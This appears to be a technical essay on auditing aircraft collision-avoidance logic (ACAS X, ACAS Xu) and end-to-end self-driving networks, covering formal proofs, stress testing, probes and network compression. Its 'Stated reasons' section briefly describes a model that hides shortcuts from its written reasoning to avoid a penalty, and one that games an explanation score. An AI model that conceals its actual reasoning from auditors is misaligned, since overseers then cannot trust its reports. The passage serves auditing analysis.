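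The weight $\lambda_{\text{coll}}$ sets an explicit penalty for a collision, like the penalty ACAS X assigns to an NMAC. But ACAS X stores the expected penalties on board and compares them each time it chooses an action. In Alpamayo-R1, the penalty acts during training, and its effect is then spread across the network's parameters, mixed with everything the network learned from human examples.

Scoring a path against a recording cannot show how other drivers would have responded to it. Waymo therefore trains its driving network by reinforcement learning in a simulator. NVIDIA (2026) launched AlpaGym, a tool for the same kind of training, in June.

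*Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving* (Rowe, Girgis and colleagues, 2026) used no human paths. The researchers first trained a small "teacher" network by reinforcement learning, in simulated traffic made up of copies of itself. The teacher received exact positions instead of images. Each copy had randomly chosen weights on penalties such as collisions and discomfort, so the traffic included both cautious and aggressive drivers. A larger camera-based network then drove in the simulator and learned to match the teacher's path in the situations it encountered. Finally, the researchers adapted only its image-processing part to real camera images. On HUGSIM, a photorealistic driving simulator, the adapted network averaged 38.5 points, against 35.7 for a network of the same design trained on human paths. In the scenes rated "extreme", however, it scored 21.6 and the network trained on human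 paths scored 32.5.

### Replay and closed-loop tests

The easiest test to run replays a recording and measures how far the network's path is from the human driver's. Engineers call this *open-loop* testing because the network's output has no effect on what happens next. NVIDIA explains that if the network's path changes lanes, the car alongside may continue as recorded. Replay also hides compounding error, in which small mistakes carry the car into situations that the recordings do not cover.

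In *closed-loop* testing, a simulator carries out each action and generates the images the cameras would record next. Some simulators close the loop only partly. In the 75 difficult scenes NVIDIA used to test Alpamayo-R1, other road users kept to their recorded paths whatever the car did. NVIDIA also excluded events in which the car had strayed more than 4 metres from its recorded path, to limit the effect of flawed images. With these restrictions, Alpamayo-R1 left the road 35% less often and had 25% fewer close encounters than a version that produced only paths.

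NVIDIA's *Alpamayo 2 Super* (2026) is a much larger successor, with 34 billion parameters and about 115,000 hours of training video. On replays of difficult scenes, the best of its six proposed paths was on average 0.91 metres from the human driver's. In closed-loop tests it scored 1.50, which by the definition in *Alpamayo-R1* means an average of 1.5 kilometres between close encounters or departures from the road. NVIDIA chose hard scenes, so this is a poor measure of everyday driving, but the frequency of these failures could not be inferred from a replay error of under a metre.

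Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) also calls replay insufficient. In Waymo's simulator, surrounding traffic responds to the car. The Waymo World Model, which Waymo (2026) introduced in February, can generate camera and lidar (laser ranging) data for rare events such as a vehicle driving the wrong way. Waymo warns that without a good Critic, the driving network would risk "grading its own homework". Some of that risk remains because the driving network, the simulator and the Critic all derive from one large network, so a wrong assumption about how cyclists behave could affect all three.

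### What the developers build

Tesla has moved furthest from the modular approach, in which separate components detect objects, predict their movements and plan a path. It replaced these modules with an end-to-end network, though they were "so much easier to debug", according to its head of AI, Ashok Elluswamy, quoted in Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla’s self-driving systems are more similar than people think*. Wayve, a British company that supplies driving software to carmakers, also trains a single network for the whole driving task. Its chief executive, Alex Kendall, said in Sequoia Capital's *How End-to-End Learning Created Autonomous Driving 2.0* that the company wants one large network it can adapt quickly to each customer's needs, rather than a separate network for each.

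Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026) describes the Tesla and Wayve systems as turning raw sensor data directly into steering commands. On this description, the steering does not depend on a list of detected objects that an engineer could check, although such a network can still produce one as an extra output.

Waymo trains its system end to end as well, but builds in outputs that people can read. One component combines camera, lidar and radar data, and another, based on Google's Gemini model, interprets unusual scenes such as a burning vehicle. A third uses their results to predict what other road users will do and to propose paths. The components exchange learned lists of numbers that have no fixed meaning to a person. They also produce a list of objects, their attributes, such as type, and a map of the road. Engineers can inspect these outputs, and a separate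 checker uses them to test each proposed path. Since the learned numbers also influence the path, the object list may not fully explain it.

Alpamayo 2 Super can output an explanation, a high-level action such as "yield", and boxes around the objects it refers to. NVIDIA's engineers can use these to look for the source of a failure. Without special training, however, such a network can output an intention and then follow a path that contradicts it. *Alpamayo-R1* lists this as a known weakness of imitation, so its training rewards agreement between the stated intention and the path. In cars, NVIDIA plans to run a compressed version with about 2 billion parameters alongside a conventional driving system, and another component will choose between their paths. The plan appears in Nikkei Business' *E2E自動運転サミット2026 イベントリポート* (2026), a sponsored account of an industry summit.

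*On the Sample Complexity of End-to-end Training vs. Semantic Abstraction Training* (Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua, 2016) describes the modular approach of Mobileye, an Israeli supplier of driver-assistance technology. One module detects vehicles from camera images, another from radar, and others combine the results, find the lanes and decide what to do. Engineers may train each module as a neural network or write it by hand, whichever works better. Each module's output has a meaning that engineers can understand, so they can check it separately.

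### The case for learning the whole task

The ACAS X table has five state variables, whereas a single set of images from three cameras of the kind Naumann and colleagues used contains about 1.8 million numbers. A modular system reduces these numbers to a list of objects, lanes and signals, and the planner receives only that list. The list might give a pedestrian's position but leave out that they are looking at a phone. Elluswamy also argues, in a passage quoted in *A Debate About the Soul of Autonomous Driving*, that the boundary between perception, prediction and planning is ill-defined.

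Elluswamy's other argument concerns the cost function. He says that "codifying human values was really difficult" and that learning them from data is easier. His example, in Briefly's *Tesla VP explains why end-to-end AI is the future of self-driving*, is deciding whether to drive around a puddle. An engineer coding this decision would have to assign numbers to the splash, the discomfort of swerving, and the use of part of another lane, and these numbers would vary with the traffic. Human drivers make such trade-offs constantly, and recordings of their driving show the results. The recordings also include bad habits, so the argument works only if the developer selects recordings well.

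The third argument is that learned systems improve predictably with more data and computing power. *Scaling Laws of Motion Forecasting and Planning* (Baniodeh, Goel and colleagues, 2025) tested this at Waymo with 447,000 hours of human driving and 84 networks of up to 118 million parameters. Prediction error fell roughly as a power law, so each tenfold increase in computing power cut it by about the same percentage. Extra computing power was best used by increasing the size of the network about 1.5 times as fast as the amount of data. The number of failed scenarios in closed-loop simulation also fell, following a similar curve.

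That count covers more than safety, because a scenario failed if the car collided or if it made much more or much less progress than the human driver had. Fewer failures could therefore partly mean less hesitation. The networks took a list of road users, traffic lights and road lines as input, so they were not fully end-to-end. Their error appeared to be levelling off, and Baniodeh and colleagues suspect that information missing from this list is one reason. This gives some support to Elluswamy's complaint about boundaries.

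Naumann and colleagues ran the comparable experiment from camera images, with 16 to 8,192 hours of driving. Doubling the data from 4,096 to 8,192 hours reduced the error at the end of the three-second path from 0.936 to 0.912 metres, or 2.6%. By their estimate, a further 5% improvement would take about 273,000 more hours. If the error at 16 hours counts as 1, the curve they fitted is

$$\text{error} = 0.543 + 1.358\,x^{-0.396}$$

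where $x$ is the number of hours. At 8,192 hours this gives 0.581, so even unlimited data of the same kind could reduce this network's error by only another 7% or so. Part of the limit came from the network's size. A larger one, with 31.5 million parameters instead of 18.4 million, reached the same error with about 3,000 hours.

Their closed-loop results were worse. On two simulated motorway routes with little traffic, the distance driven between departures from the road levelled off at about one kilometre once training data reached 256 hours. Neither a larger planning component nor altered training images helped. Waymo's researchers had about 55 times as much data, and their networks were not affected by the difference between real and simulated images, so the two results are compatible. However, better scores on replay do not guarantee better driving. Neither study measures how fast the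 rate of serious crashes falls, the figure that matters most for safety.

### The case for separate modules

Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua ask how much data it takes to know that a system is good enough. If the acceptable failure rate is $\varepsilon$ per example and the true rate is twice that, one failure is expected in every $1/(2\varepsilon)$ examples. For an acceptable rate of one in a billion, that is one failure in every 500 million examples, and with far fewer examples nobody could tell this system from an acceptable one. They add that training would probably need several orders of magnitude more data than this check.

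Modules offer a way round the problem. Suppose a car hits another vehicle only if three separate detectors all miss it. If $z_t$ is a miss by detector $t$, the probability of a failure $g$ satisfies

$$\Pr[g] \le c^{T}\prod_{t=1}^{T} \Pr[z_t]$$

with $T = 3$. The factor $c$ limits how much likelier a miss becomes once the earlier detectors have missed too. If each detector misses one vehicle in a million and $c = 1.1$, the bound is about $1.3 \times 10^{-18}$. Engineers can check a rate of one in a million with some millions of examples, so they can support a very small figure for the whole without ever observing a complete failure.

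The weak point is $c$. Suppose dense fog affects all three detectors, so that after one miss the next detector also misses one time in a hundred. The chance of a complete failure is then $10^{-6} \times 10^{-2} \times 10^{-2}$, or one in ten billion, which is nearly a hundred million times higher. Measuring $c$ directly is hardly possible, because confirming that the second detector still misses only about one in a million of the vehicles the first has missed would take about a million such misses, and therefore a trillion examples. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua rely on prior knowledge instead, arguing, for example, that vehicles in dangerous positions are close to the car and so easier to detect. This is plausible for a car directly ahead, but less so for a child stepping out from behind a parked van.

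Their bound for the whole system also includes a term for failures that happen even when every module works. They give a tyre explosion as an example and assume that such events are extremely rare. But the term also covers any situation for which nobody thought to build a module, and advocates of end-to-end learning say that engineers cannot list all of these. The argument does establish that, however a system was built, testing only the complete system cannot show a very low failure rate without an enormous number of examples.

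More recent theory, not specific to driving, supports the modular side on how much training data is needed, though not in every case. For a model that works in steps, *Sample Complexity of Autoregressive Reasoning* (2026) proves that the number of examples needed does not grow with the number of steps if every step is labelled, but can grow in proportion to it if only the final answer is. *A Theory of Learning with Autoregressive Chain of Thought* (2025) gives a counterexample in which end-to-end learning is easier, because the individual steps are hard to learn but the final answer does not depend on the hard part.

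Drawing on Waymo's experience, its vice president of onboard software, Srikanth Thirumalai, told Axios that purely end-to-end systems could not meet the company's safety bar at its scale of operation. Neither the interview nor Waymo's accompanying post gives figures for that comparison, and Axios notes that the standards Waymo wants would favour a company with Waymo's head start. At the summit that Nikkei Business covered, a speaker from PwC Consulting said most developers now combine the two approaches, using rules to enforce safety limits and an end-to-end network to judge the situation.

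## What can an auditor check in each?

An auditor may want to read a safety system's assumptions, such as the assumed reaction time of pilots, or its objective, meaning how it weighs a collision against a needless alarm. They may also want to predict what the system will do in a particular situation, or to prove that something holds in every situation, for example that the system never orders a climb into another aircraft. With optimised logic, the assumptions and objective are very easy to read, but proving that something holds in every situation is much harder.

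### Reading the assumptions and the objective

The assumptions behind the ACAS X prototype fit on a page or two: how much aircraft accelerate at random, how likely a pilot is to respond each second, and how the cost of an alert compares with that of a near mid-air collision (NMAC). A pilot who thinks the response times are too optimistic can object without reading the logic table. An auditor can also recompute the table from the same model and costs, and should get the same numbers, apart from rounding. The online costs that ACAS X adds in flight need a separate review.

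For a learned policy, the auditor can read the training objective and the rules for choosing clips, and can watch a sample of the recordings, but the assumptions the network has learned from those recordings are not written down anywhere. *What Probing Reveals about Autonomous Driving* describes driving policies that were trained on recorded traffic, then tested in scenes with all other vehicles removed. The policies left the road more often and made less progress towards their goals, even though an empty road should be easier to drive. Most of the recordings show several vehicles, and the policies had apparently learned to depend on other vehicles being present. Nobody chose this dependence, and an auditor would not have found it by reading the objective. More training data reduced the effect.

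The learned system's objective is no easier to check. The drivers' trade-offs are only implicit in the recordings, and an auditor cannot tell how much any added penalties still influence the finished network.

### Predicting the action in one situation

The two kinds are more alike here, because an auditor can run either system. For ACAS X, this means looking up the decision in the table, which also shows the costs of the rejected actions and therefore how close the decision was.

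A trained network with its random sampling switched off also gives the same output for the same input, so engineers can replay an incident from the recorded camera images, change one thing and see whether the path changes. In *Mechanistic Interpretability for End-to-End Self-Driving*, Gagvani, Namikas and colleagues (2026) did this with ordinary scenes and a small network that drives from one front camera. They edited only the image, keeping the car's past motion and route instruction fixed. Turning a green light red changed the network's output from a path that continued to one that stopped, and inserting a stop sign produced a shorter path.

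Testing the network on an edited image shows what it does with that image. An ACAS X state is a short list of numbers, so an auditor can say exactly which neighbouring states they have tried, but nobody can list all the images that contain a stop sign. An image-editing model may also change more than the traffic light, which can make the test misleading.

### Proving that an advisory is safe

No collision avoidance system can prevent every collision, because two aircraft may already be too close to avoid each other. *A Formally Verified Hybrid System for Safe Advisories* (Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues, 2016) therefore defines a *safe region* for a given advisory, the set of positions and speeds from which following the advisory rules out a near mid-air collision (NMAC).

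Take an order to climb at 1,500 feet per minute. The pilot must accelerate upwards at a quarter of *g* or more until the aircraft reaches that rate, and then climb at least that fast. The slowest permitted response traces a curve, and every other permitted response lies on or above it. Let $v$ be the aircraft's present vertical speed, $v_{lo}$ the ordered speed and $a$ the acceleration. Once the aircraft has reached the ordered speed, the height it has gained after $t$ seconds is at least

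$$h_n(t) = v_{lo}\,t - \frac{(v_{lo}-v)^2}{2a}$$

Suppose the intruder is flying level, at a horizontal distance $r$ and a height $h$ above, and the gap is closing at speed $r_v$. The climb is safe if, at every moment $t$,

$$|r - r_v t| > 500 \text{ ft} \quad \text{or} \quad h < h_n(t) - 100 \text{ ft}$$

If the system's own aircraft is level and the intruder is 4,000 feet ahead, closing at 200 feet per second, the two come within 500 feet horizontally after 17.5 seconds. By then the slowest permitted climb has gained about 399 feet, so the order to climb is safe for any intruder less than 299 feet above. If the pilot flies level for five seconds before responding, the gain is 274 feet and the limit falls to 174 feet. The proofs also cover worse cases, including a pilot who flies the wrong way during the delay.

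Jeannin and colleagues proved the general result in KeYmaera X, a program that checks every step of proofs about systems that combine continuous motion with discrete decisions. If each advisory falls inside its safe region, no near mid-air collision (NMAC) can occur, however the pilot complies with the advisory. The proof represents delays and accelerations as symbols rather than fixed values, so it also applies to later versions of ACAS X.

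The ACAS X table is too large to prove safe directly, so no such proof was attempted. Its entries define 29,212,664 interpolation regions in a five-dimensional space, and *Formally Verified Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance Games in ACAS X* (Cleaveland, Mitsch and Platzer, 2021) gives the total as "at least half a trillion cases to consider". In each case, a direct proof would have to follow every possible flight path, with the system consulting the table again every second. With safe regions, checking a table entry means finding its advisory and calculating whether the state lies inside that advisory's region.

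### What the comparison found

*Formal Verification of ACAS X, an Industrial Airborne Collision Avoidance System* (Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues, 2015) checks a version of the system called run 13, which looks up its advice in two tables. The first covers 698,819 combinations of distance, closing speed and angle, and estimates when the aircraft will meet. The second gives the costs for that time and for 928,125 combinations of relative altitude, vertical speeds and current advisory. Together the tables make 648.6 billion states, and the paper compares the advice at these points with the safe regions.

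A test with a three-second pilot delay found 15.2 billion counterexamples, or 2.3% of the total. A counterexample is a state in which the table's choice falls outside its safe region although another available choice would fall inside. The 2016 paper reports nearly the same counts, but explains that the test covered only the roughly 196 billion states in which no advisory was already in force. Counterexamples make up nearly 8% of those states. In another 10 to 13 billion states, no available advisory passed the test.

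In one counterexample, the system's own aircraft is climbing at 3,000 feet per minute towards an intruder that is 1,200 feet higher and descending just as fast. Without an advisory, the two would reach the same altitude after 12 seconds and be about 1,000 feet apart vertically by the time they met horizontally. The table gives "do not climb". If the pilot levels off and no later advisory corrects this one, the intruder descends to within 67 feet of the aircraft's altitude just as they meet. The developers traced the fault largely to poor estimates of the time until the aircraft meet, and began improving those estimates. They had already found a very similar case in their own simulations, so simulation as well as proof could reveal the fault.

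Most of the 15 billion are less serious than this, because the test assumes that the pilot follows the first advisory forever. ACAS X often starts with a mild advisory and strengthens it only if necessary. When the researchers ran many of the counterexamples through the full system, later advisories resolved a good number of them. They then proved a looser region, which they call *safeable*, that allows one later correction. This left between 32 million and 899 million counterexamples, depending on the assumed pilot delay and acceleration, or under half a percent of the states whichever total is used as the base.

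These remaining cases matter more because, after the table's first order, no later order may be able to keep the aircraft apart. In one case, both aircraft are descending. The intruder starts 300 feet above and descends faster, so the gap slowly closes. The table gives "maintain descent". The strongest descent the system can order later is 2,500 feet per minute, which is too slow to get clear of an intruder descending at 3,000 feet per minute. An order to climb at the start would have kept them apart.

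Jeannin and colleagues call the comparison a thorough test and not a verification, because they checked only the grid points. Between those points, the system can give an order that it gives at neither of them. Suppose, as an invented example, that at one grid point a climb costs 0, a descent 10 and levelling off 4, and that at the next point the climb and descent costs are swapped. Halfway between, the climb and the descent both average 5 and levelling off still costs 4, so the system orders a level-off, which a check of the two points would miss.

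The comparison also left out the online costs and assumed perfect knowledge of both aircraft's positions. It assumed that the intruder flies in a straight line at constant speed, an assumption that Cleaveland, Mitsch and Platzer set out to relax. They treat the encounter as a game between two players, each choosing accelerations without knowing what the other will choose. If the intruder can accelerate vertically at up to $c$, the system's own aircraft has a winning strategy from any state in the safe region provided it can manage at least $a_{lo} + c$, where $a_{lo}$ is the acceleration that the advisory requires. Against an intruder capable of a quarter of *g*, it would need to manage half a *g*.

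Cleaveland and colleagues also proved a version in which the intruder can change its horizontal direction within limits, though only for a single advisory that never changes. The earlier theorem covers every response the advisory permits, while the game proof shows only that some safe response exists, and a pilot who does the minimum to comply might not fly it.

Proofs of this kind have become easier to maintain, which helps an auditor who has to repeat the work whenever the design changes. The 2016 work used two descriptions of the safe region, one that is easy to reason about and one that a computer can check quickly. Carrying the safety proof from the first to the second took over 200 steps by hand. *Refactoring-as-Propositions* (Prebet and Platzer, 2026) cut that to 16.

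### Searching for likely failures

A proof says nothing about how often a bad state arises. Ordinary random simulation estimates how often, but with a mature system it can run for a very long time without producing a single failure to study. *Adaptive stress testing* turns the search itself into a reinforcement learning problem. Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues (2018), in *Adaptive Stress Testing*, put prototypes of ACAS X in a simulator and let a search algorithm choose the random manoeuvres that the pilots make when they are not following an advisory. The algorithm tries to maximise

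$$\sum_t \log p(x_t \mid s_t) + \begin{cases} R_E & \text{if the encounter ends in an NMAC} \\ -d & \text{if it does not} \end{cases}$$

Here $x_t$ is the manoeuvre at second $t$, $s_t$ is the state, $d$ is the miss distance between the aircraft and $R_E$ is a fixed reward. The miss distance draws the search towards close encounters, and the sum of log probabilities favours manoeuvres that pilots could plausibly make. Without that sum, the search would mostly find pilots swerving into each other at the last moment.

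The search found NMACs in 18 of 100 two-aircraft encounters, while random sampling with the same computing time found none. In several cases, the aircraft crossed in altitude after the advisory but before the pilot responded, so a climb that was correct when ordered began below the other aircraft. In others, the pilot first flew against the order, or one aircraft turned unusually fast. Lee and colleagues judged these combinations very rare in operation. The figure of 18 in 100 measures how well the search works and cannot be used to estimate how often ACAS X fails in service.

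The search found a near mid-air collision (NMAC) in 25 of 100 three-aircraft encounters and exposed a design flaw. ACAS X coordinates aircraft in pairs, so one aircraft can receive contradictory messages from the other two. That aircraft normally stays level while the others go around it. In some encounters, all three received contradictory messages, so they all held the same vertical rate and kept converging. The development team already knew about this problem, which also affects TCAS.

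Lee and colleagues also searched from 2,700 starting positions for flight paths on which only one of the two systems had an NMAC. They found 28 on which a later ACAS X prototype had one and TCAS did not, and 39 on which TCAS had one and the prototype did not. In some of the 28, the aircraft were climbing or descending very fast, and ACAS X alerted too late. The delay is a direct result of the optimisation, which trades some extra risk in rare encounters for fewer alerts in common ones. A reader of the cost table could have predicted that such cases exist, but could hardly have predicted which ones.

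An auditor of optimised logic should not expect to understand the whole table, because nobody does. Its designers can read the model, the costs and the solution method, but they still needed 648 billion comparisons and a purpose-built search to learn where its advice goes wrong. Their advantage is that they can trace a bad advisory back to a timing estimate or an alert cost, change it and solve the model again.

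An auditor can use the stress test on a learned policy just as well as on optimised logic, provided the simulator is good enough. Lee and colleagues tested ACAS X without looking inside the program, and other researchers have applied the same method to self-driving cars.

### Looking inside a learned policy

An auditor cannot state a safety theorem for a large camera-based policy in terms of the network's input, because no one can write a formula for the set of camera images that contain a pedestrian. A safe region, by contrast, is a formula in a few measurable quantities. Proof is more tractable for small networks with a handful of numerical inputs, such as those that approximate the ACAS X tables.

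For large networks, an auditor is left with inspection. The easiest things to inspect are *intermediate outputs*, such as a list of detected objects or a map of occupied space. These can show that a network missed a cyclist but, as Gagvani and colleagues point out, they don't show which internal features the planner used to choose its path. A cyclist may appear in the list and still have had no influence on the steering.

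Gagvani and colleagues found those features by training *sparse autoencoders*, which re-express a network's internal activity as a large set of features, only a few of them active at a time. The features fell into four groups: left turns, right turns, slow straight driving and fast straight driving. From the groups alone, the researchers could tell with 98.3% accuracy whether the car was meant to turn left, turn right or go straight. That accuracy is less impressive because the network receives the route instruction as an input. The instruction and the car's past motion, without the image, accounted for about two thirds of the variation in the features.

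A harder test is whether changing a feature has the effect its label suggests. The researchers picked features that responded when a red light, a stop sign or a pedestrian was added to the scene, then changed each feature directly and measured the braking. The braking changed in the expected direction in 61% of cases, compared with 50% expected by chance, and the correlation was only 0.17. The tests were open-loop, so the effect of the same interventions on a moving car is not yet known. An auditor could use such features to identify possible problems in a network, but not to certify it.

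A *probe* is a simple classifier trained to predict one chosen fact from a network's internal activity. *What Probing Reveals about Autonomous Driving* used probes to examine a policy's internal predictions of where nearby vehicles would be over the next four seconds. As training data grew, the policies got better at disregarding distant vehicles, but they barely distinguished nearby vehicles that were approaching from those moving away. Before simulated collisions, the vehicle about to be hit stood out clearly only in the last second, too late to avoid it. This is more useful to an investigator than a collision count because it suggests that the policy failed to anticipate the collision and that harder braking would not have fixed the problem.

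The researchers then altered the policy's internal prediction of another vehicle's position, either to create a conflict or to correct a mistake. The planned path changed as it should in 36 of 59 cases for a policy trained by behaviour cloning and 37 of 58 for one trained by reinforcement learning, so these predictions often influence the plan. However, the policies worked from lists of vehicles rather than camera images, and the probes located vehicles only to within squares 12.5 metres wide. A probe that finds nothing also doesn't show that the information is absent, since the network may hold it in a form that a simple classifier cannot detect.

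Internal features are worth reading only if they reveal something that the car's outward behaviour does not. *Auditing Latent-Space Monitors for Autonomous Driving* (2026) compares two monitors for a driving network called VAD. One reads 512 numbers from inside the planner, while the other reads 24 numbers that describe the driving command, the car's own motion and the path the planner outputs. If the second monitor predicts trouble equally well, the internal features add nothing to the audit.

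### Stated reasons

Networks such as Alpamayo-R1 write out a reason before they produce a path, for example that the car is slowing for a cyclist. An auditor can read this reason without special tools, but it may be plausible without being the actual cause of the path. NVIDIA trains the network to make the reason and the path agree, but this discourages only open contradictions. If the car slowed because the vehicle ahead was slowing, and the written reason was a cyclist, the output would still pass the agreement check.

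Training can also make a model's stated reasons less informative. Suppose developers try to stop a model from taking shortcuts by penalising it whenever its written reasoning mentions one. The model can avoid the penalty by giving up shortcuts or by taking them without mentioning them. In the second case, an auditor who read only the reasoning would conclude that the model was taking fewer shortcuts.

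NVIDIA's training rewards good explanations instead of penalising admissions, but it also scores the kind of text that an auditor would later rely on. A network may be able to improve that score by changing what it writes without changing what it does. It is therefore safer to treat a stated reason as a hypothesis and test it. If the network says the car slowed for a cyclist, the auditor can remove the cyclist from the recorded scene, run the network again and see whether the car still slows down.

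## What changed when the optimised table was replaced by a neural network?

Comparing ACAS X with a driving network mixes several differences together, because the task, the sensors and the source of the objective all change at once. ACAS Xu, the version for unmanned aircraft, offers something closer to a controlled comparison. Engineers kept its task, model and costs, and changed only the form of the policy, from a table to neural networks trained to reproduce it. (Reinforcement learning on the same task would have changed the optimisation too.)

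### Why the table had to shrink

ACAS Xu chooses among five advisories: a weak left or right turn (1.5 degrees per second), a strong left or right turn (3 degrees per second), or "clear of conflict", which means no turn is needed. Its table has seven variables: the intruder's distance, bearing and relative heading, the two aircraft's speeds, the time until they lose vertical separation, and the previous advisory. Dynamic programming over a grid of these variables makes the table hundreds of gigabytes in size. Engineers thinned the grid by a factor of 180, which left 120 million states with one score per advisory, or over 2 GB.

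*Deep Neural Network Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (Julian, Kochenderfer and Owen) estimates that anything under 120 MB would fit on older avionics. Newer hardware could hold the table, but certifying that hardware takes time and money. Decision trees, which sort states through a chain of threshold tests, compressed the table poorly. Trees of up to 100 MB gave a different advisory from the table in more than 6% of states, compared with 2% for a 2.4 MB neural network.

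### Training the copy

The network takes the seven variables as input and outputs a score for each of the five advisories. In many states the two best advisories have almost the same score, so a tiny error can swap their order. Training on squared error penalises such an error no more than any other error of the same size.

Julian and colleagues therefore used an *asymmetric loss*, which penalises an error more heavily if it could change the choice. Julian and Kochenderfer (2019), in *Guaranteeing Safety for Neural Network-Based Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, write out a later version. Let $e$ be the network's score minus the table's, and $N$ the number of advisories:

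$$\ell = \begin{cases} c\,(N-1)\,(e^2 + |e|) & \text{if the best advisory scores too low} \\ c\,(e^2 + |e|) & \text{if any other advisory scores too high} \\ e^2 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

They set $c$ to 40. With five advisories, scoring the best one 0.1 too high gives a loss of 0.01, while scoring it 0.1 too low gives a loss of 17.6. The factor $N-1$ compensates for each state having only one best advisory and $N-1$ others.

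The 2018 network preserved 90–94% of the table's turn advisories when trained with an asymmetric loss, but only 72–74% with plain squared error. Training it to output just the winning advisory would have been easier, but the researchers kept each advisory's score because ACAS Xu needs the scores to weigh the states it might be in and to combine results for several intruders.

### Average performance

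In 1.5 million simulated encounters, the single network had 1.27 near mid-air collisions (NMACs) per 10,000 encounters, compared with 1.55 for the table. But it took 50 times as long to run, and the system may have to deal with 30 intruders within a second. The researchers therefore divided the work among 45 small networks, one for each combination of nine time values and five previous advisories. Only one runs for any given state, which made the set slightly faster than the table. Together, the networks took up less than 3 MB.

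They also revised the table, which had too often interrupted an alert with a premature "clear of conflict", and ran a new comparison on 10 million encounters:

| Version | NMACs per 10,000 encounters | Alerts | Reversals | Interrupted alerts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Revised table | 1.47 | 67.1% | 2.7% | 9.7% |
| 45 networks, first attempt | 1.85 | 56.7% | 4.8% | 7.0% |
| With one penalty handled separately | 1.56 | 61.0% | 4.4% | 7.5% |
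| Also trained with online costs | 1.45 | 65.1% | 3.1% | 8.0% |

The first set of small networks led to 25% more NMACs than the table. Part of the cause was a penalty for ending an alert while the aircraft were still on course to pass within 4,000 feet of each other. The penalty makes the scores drop abruptly at the edge of a narrow band of states. The networks compute continuous functions, so they reproduced the drop badly, and trying to fit it worsened their scores elsewhere. The researchers removed the penalty from the training data and applied it to the network's output with ordinary code.

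The online costs, which are hand-set penalties that the system adds in flight, had also stopped working properly. The asymmetric loss had widened the gap between the best and second-best scores, so penalties that designers had sized for the table were often too small to change the choice. The researchers fixed this by adding the online costs before deciding which advisory to treat as the best in training.

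An engineer can change one entry in a table and leave the rest alone, but a network's weights affect its output everywhere. When Julian and colleagues deleted connections from a large network to speed it up, its advisories changed at scattered points across the whole state space.

After both repairs, the networks were about as safe as the table on average. With every encounter counted equally, the totals were 1,451 NMACs against 1,472, a difference that could be due to chance. Julian and colleagues attribute the cases where the networks did better to the networks' smoothness, since this table uses the nearest grid point. A table that interpolated between grid points might have done as well.

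### Checking every input in a region

Simulation tests only some of the possible inputs, and a network may behave unexpectedly between the tested ones. *Safety Verification of Neural Network Controlled Systems* (Clavière, Asselin and colleagues, 2020) explains that the usual checks on avionics software are of little help because they compare a program with a complete specification. A network's specification is usually a set of examples, and training does not guarantee that the network fits even those.

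Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *Reluplex*, presented a program that can prove statements about all the inputs in a region. Such a statement, called a *property*, pairs a region of inputs with a condition on the output. One example covers an intruder 1,500 to 1,800 feet away, almost straight ahead and flying towards the aircraft, with both at 960 feet per second or more. In that region, "clear of conflict" must never be the best advisory. Reluplex searches for an input that breaks the condition. If it can show that there is none, the property holds for every input in the region, including those between the grid points. (Reluplex uses rounded arithmetic, so a small doubt remains.)

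The search relies on the networks' simple arithmetic. Each network has 300 hidden units, called *rectified linear units* (ReLUs). Each unit adds up its weighted inputs, then outputs the sum if it is positive and zero otherwise. Once we know which sums are positive, the network reduces to a linear formula that linear programming can check.

An invented network with two such units shows the method. It computes $y = \max(0, x) + \max(0, -x)$, and the property to prove is that $y$ never exceeds 1.5 when $x$ is between −1 and 1. If only the first unit is positive, $y = x$, and if only the second is positive, $y = -x$, so $y$ is at most 1 in either case. If neither is positive, $x$ and $y$ are both 0. The two units cannot both be positive, so the property holds for every $x$ in the range.

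With 300 units there are $2^{300}$ cases, or about $2 \times 10^{90}$. Reluplex avoids most of them by letting a unit's rule fail temporarily and repairing it later. It splits a unit into its two cases only after five repairs. Each split also narrows the values the other units can take, and splitting about a tenth of the units was often enough to settle the rest.

Katz, Barrett and colleagues tested ten properties. The property about the oncoming intruder held in all 42 networks they tested it on, as did a similar one about a slower aircraft ahead. Four properties, each concerning a single network, also held. Another required "clear of conflict" to score better than a set threshold when a much slower intruder is far away. It held in 41 networks, after about 110 hours of computing, and the search timed out on the other four. The search also timed out on a property that forbade strong turns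 when vertical separation is large.

Two properties failed. In 35 of 36 networks, "clear of conflict" could be the worst-scoring option when the intruder was distant and much slower. The researchers later decided this was acceptable because the networks strongly favour repeating the previous advisory. A property can therefore fail because the expectation behind it was wrong. The other failure was a real error. After a weak left turn, with large vertical separation, the network should advise either continuing the turn or ending it, but for some inputs it contradicted the table by giving a different advisory. This discrepancy had already appeared in simulations, and the researchers planned to retrain the network.

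These networks and properties are still a standard test for verification tools. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (2026) allowed just under two minutes for each of 186 checks, some of which had originally taken days or never finished.

### Following an encounter to the end

A network that satisfied all ten properties could still steer an aircraft into a collision. Each property concerns one advisory at one moment, but a collision follows from a series of advisories and the motion between them. *Closed-loop* verification includes that motion and checks whether any starting state can lead to a collision.

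*Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe* (Bak and Tran, 2022) ran such a check on the 45 networks under the generous assumptions that sensors are perfect, the aircraft obeys at once, and the intruder flies straight at constant speed. The method works backwards from the collision. It divides all possible collision states into about 1.3 million small sets, calculates where the aircraft could have been one second earlier, and keeps only the positions from which the networks would have given the advisory in question. If repeating this step leads back to a point beyond the system's range of ten nautical miles, an encounter can begin there and end in a collision. To keep the number of cases finite, the method rounds positions, speeds and angles before the network receives them.

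Bak and Tran's analysis found collisions in less than a minute, and the collisions also occurred when they were replayed without rounding. In one, a faster intruder was approaching from behind. The aircraft was already moving clear of the intruder's path, but the networks turned it back. In another, the advisory switched from a weak left turn to a strong right turn a few seconds before the collision, just as the intruder's bearing passed from −180 to 180 degrees. Both angles describe the same direction, but the network receives them as numbers at opposite ends of a scale.

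With the aircraft's own speed restricted to 1,000–1,200 feet per second, Bak and Tran could prove the system safe only if they kept the rounding. At 964 feet per second, they found a collision with the original networks. Random simulation under the same ideal assumptions rarely found such collisions. When the aircraft were at the same altitude, 1.5 million runs produced about 17 on average, and when their relative altitude was changing, most batches of 1.5 million runs produced none.

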